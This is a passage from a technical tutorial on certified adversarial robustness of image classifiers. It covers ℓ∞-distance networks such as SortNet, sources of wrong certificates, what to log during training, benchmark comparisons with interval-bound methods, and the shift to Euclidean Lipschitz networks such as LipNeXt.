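|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 8.25/255 | 8.25/255 |
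| 1000 | 1.05 | 8.25/255 | 7.84/255 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 8.25/255 | 4.97/255 |
| 8 | 568 | 8.25/255 | 0.015/255 |

At p = 1000 the reported radius is about 5% too large. Only images with margins between 16/255 and 16.8/255 are wrongly certified, so certified accuracy barely changes and the mistake is easy to overlook. At p = 8 the reported radius can be 568 times too large, and amplification also enlarges the margins. Most correctly classified images might therefore be certified, and the reported certified accuracy could come close to clean accuracy.

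Dividing the radius by the bound on the relaxed network's Lipschitz constant gives a correct certificate for that network. At p = 1000, this reduces the radius only slightly.

Certifiers can also be wrong for numerical reasons. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, one of the Euclidean methods. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius. The power method, a common way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, can also make certificates wrong. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

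An ℓ∞-distance net avoids this danger because nobody has to estimate its constant, but rounding errors remain. Identity-map initialisation produces distances of about 10, and 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.000001 apart. The layers don't amplify rounding errors, so the errors from six layers only add up, and raising the required margin by 0.0001 should cover them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for training, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, which is almost the entire margin required at 8/255. The final scores therefore need at least 32-bit arithmetic.

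### What to log during training

A useful log contains the current p, the calculated bound, the measured local constant, the shares of training images with margins above θ and below zero, and certified accuracy at p = ∞. Certified accuracy can be measured by copying the network, setting p to infinity in the copy, refreshing its running averages with a few batches and counting the margins above 2ε. This takes only seconds, so it can be done every ten epochs. The check should use images held back from the training set, because choosing settings on the test images would bias the final result.

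Early in training, certified accuracy at p = ∞ will be low for almost any network, because the weights suit p = 8. Its trend, and its difference from other runs at the same epoch, are more informative than its value. Zhang and colleagues plotted the margin shares for both of their losses and found the collapse described earlier only with the hinge loss. Most of the other readings in this table are inferences from the formulas:

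| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The share above θ is high at p = 8 and collapses as p rises, and certified accuracy stays low | Amplification let images reach zero loss too early. Raise θ in step with the bound, or use the combined loss. |
| The share above θ collapses, but certified accuracy keeps rising | The scores are shrinking with the constant, which does no harm. |
| The share above θ is near zero throughout | The loss rewards the average margin regardless of ε. Lower θ or cap the hinge loss. |
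| The measured constant is near one at small p, and certified accuracy is still poor | Inflation is probably not the cause. Check the initialisation and the size of the gradients. |
| Certified accuracy stalls or falls once p passes about 100 | The gradients are too sparse for the weights to follow the changing function. Try a slower rise in p. |
| Certified accuracy rises on training images and falls on held-back images | The network is overfitting, and longer training will not help. |
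| At p = ∞, accuracy under attack is far above certified accuracy | The network may be more robust than its margins can prove. |

### Distance networks against interval bounds

The main competitors are convolutional ReLU networks trained with IBP or a variant of it. Comparing published figures is difficult because researchers used different training schedules and verifiers and often tuned older methods poorly. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reimplemented the leading methods, tuned them all and tested them with the same seven-layer convolutional network. They certified every network with MN-BAB, a verifier that splits a difficult case into smaller ones until it decides them all or runs out of time.

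The newer variants apply IBP less strictly during training and rely on the verifier to prove robustness. SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

The table sets the best distance-based results from the SortNet paper beside the tuned results from *CTBENCH*, with clean accuracy after the slash:

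| Dataset and ε | Best distance-based network | Tuned IBP | Best method in *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% / 99.01% | 98.26% / 98.87% | TAPS, 98.52% / 99.16% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% / 98.46% | 93.80% / 98.54% | TAPS, 93.95% / 98.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% / 67.72% | 55.99% / 67.49% | MTL-IBP, 64.41% / 78.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% / 54.84% | 35.28% / 48.51% | MTL-IBP, 35.41% / 54.28% |
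| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% / 25.69% | 19.82% / 26.77% | MTL-IBP, 27.73% / 35.97% |

In 2022 SortNet had the highest certified accuracy on all five tests among the methods in its comparison that could certify a test set in reasonable time. It now leads only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by about five percentage points. Tuned IBP, the simplest competing method, now does better on MNIST and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

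The lead over MTL-IBP at 8/255 would remain even if MTL-IBP had a perfect verifier. Its accuracy under attack is 36.02% at that radius, so better verification could add only 0.6 points to its certified accuracy. Improved variants of IBP have hardly raised certified accuracy either. After tuning, IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP all reach between 35.1% and 35.4%.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distance networks such as SortNet have lower certified accuracy than MTL-IBP because they misclassify more images. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which is 67.72% for SortNet and 78.82% for MTL-IBP. SortNet still certifies a slightly larger share of the images it classifies correctly, 84% compared with 82%. At 8/255 the two have almost the same clean accuracy, and SortNet certifies 74% of its correctly classified images, compared with 65% for MTL-IBP.

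Zhang and colleagues had already noted in the follow-up paper that distance nets suit larger perturbations. They expected that at small ε the networks would make little use of their Lipschitz property but would still have problems with optimisation and generalisation. At 16/255, a radius missing from the main *CTBENCH* results, their network reached a certified accuracy of 29.04%, against 24.48% for the best IBP result they cite.

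The available comparison on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels dates from 2022. SortNet reached 9.54% certified accuracy at 1/255, compared with 8.73% for CROWN-IBP, which tightens IBP with linear bounds, and 6.13% for plain IBP. *CTBENCH* has no main result for this dataset, and given the gains from tuning on TinyImageNet, SortNet's small lead may not have lasted.

### Differences behind the numbers

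The largest difference is architecture. The CIFAR-10 distance networks are fully connected, so unlike convolutional networks, they aren't built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together or that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. The comparison therefore doesn't show how ℓ∞ distances would perform in an architecture suited to images, and Zhang and colleagues list convolutional designs as an open direction.

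Tuning favours the IBP methods in this comparison. Mao and colleagues adjusted regularisation strength until training and validation performance roughly matched, averaged weights during training for some methods, and fixed faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. At 2/255, these changes raised plain IBP's result from 52.85% to 55.99%. Nobody has retuned the distance networks to a comparable degree, although their figures in the table have a small advantage because they are the best of eight runs.

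Training budgets are harder to rank. On CIFAR-10, a 2021 version of IBP takes five times as long per epoch as SortNet on the same graphics card. But a 160-epoch IBP run would take about three hours, compared with nearly 12 for SortNet's 3000 epochs.

Distance networks are much faster to certify. SortNet certifies the whole CIFAR-10 test set in eight seconds, while MN-BAB can spend up to 1000 seconds on a single image. In practice, MN-BAB cannot certify networks produced by ordinary adversarial training; it failed on all of the first ten images within the time limit. One such network reached 42.48% accuracy under attack at 8/255, only about two points above the accuracy SortNet can prove.

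Much larger adversarially trained networks do far better under attack. Brau and colleagues cite 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure comes without a proof, and a stronger attack could lower it, but it is more than 30 points above the best certified result.

Generated images also help certified networks, though none of the results in the comparison table uses them. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added images from diffusion models to the training set. They reported a gain of 1.39 percentage points over the previous best at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Adding this gain to SortNet's 40.39% gives about 41.8%. Their gain for Euclidean perturbations of 36/255 was larger, at 3.95 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of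 the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, but they doubt this can continue indefinitely.

### The move to Euclidean perturbations

Recent work on Lipschitz networks mostly concerns Euclidean perturbations. All ten layer designs in the main table of the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues control Euclidean length, not ℓ∞ distances. The review by Luo and colleagues also uses the Euclidean norm by default.

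*LipNeXt* takes the Euclidean approach and builds its network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its Euclidean length. Earlier methods recomputed these matrices from unconstrained parameters at every step, which was slow. *LipNeXt* updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, approximated to save computation, and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. It replaces convolutions with a shift of some channels by one position, which lets neighbouring parts of the image interact. Hu and colleagues report that results keep improving as the network grows to one to two billion parameters, and that on ImageNet it improves on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to eight points at a Euclidean radius of 1.

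Like the other Euclidean results, these cannot be ranked against ℓ∞ results. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255. On 224 × 224 ImageNet images, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.66/255.

Converting a guarantee from one norm to another can weaken it, as happens with randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image by majority vote and gives a Euclidean guarantee that holds with high probability. After conversion to the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10 are 62.6% at 2/255 and about 25% at 8/255. At 16/255 the figure is 10%, no better than guessing.

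The design of *LipNeXt* does not carry over to the ℓ∞ norm either. Rotating the change (0.01, 0.01) by 45 degrees gives (0.014, 0), so its largest entry grows by 41%. With n channels, an orthogonal matrix can magnify an ℓ∞ perturbation by up to √n. The only matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are those that reorder entries and flip signs, so they cannot combine values. The shifts and the absolute-value activation would remain 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, but the network would need another operation to mix values, such as a maximum or an ℓ∞ distance.
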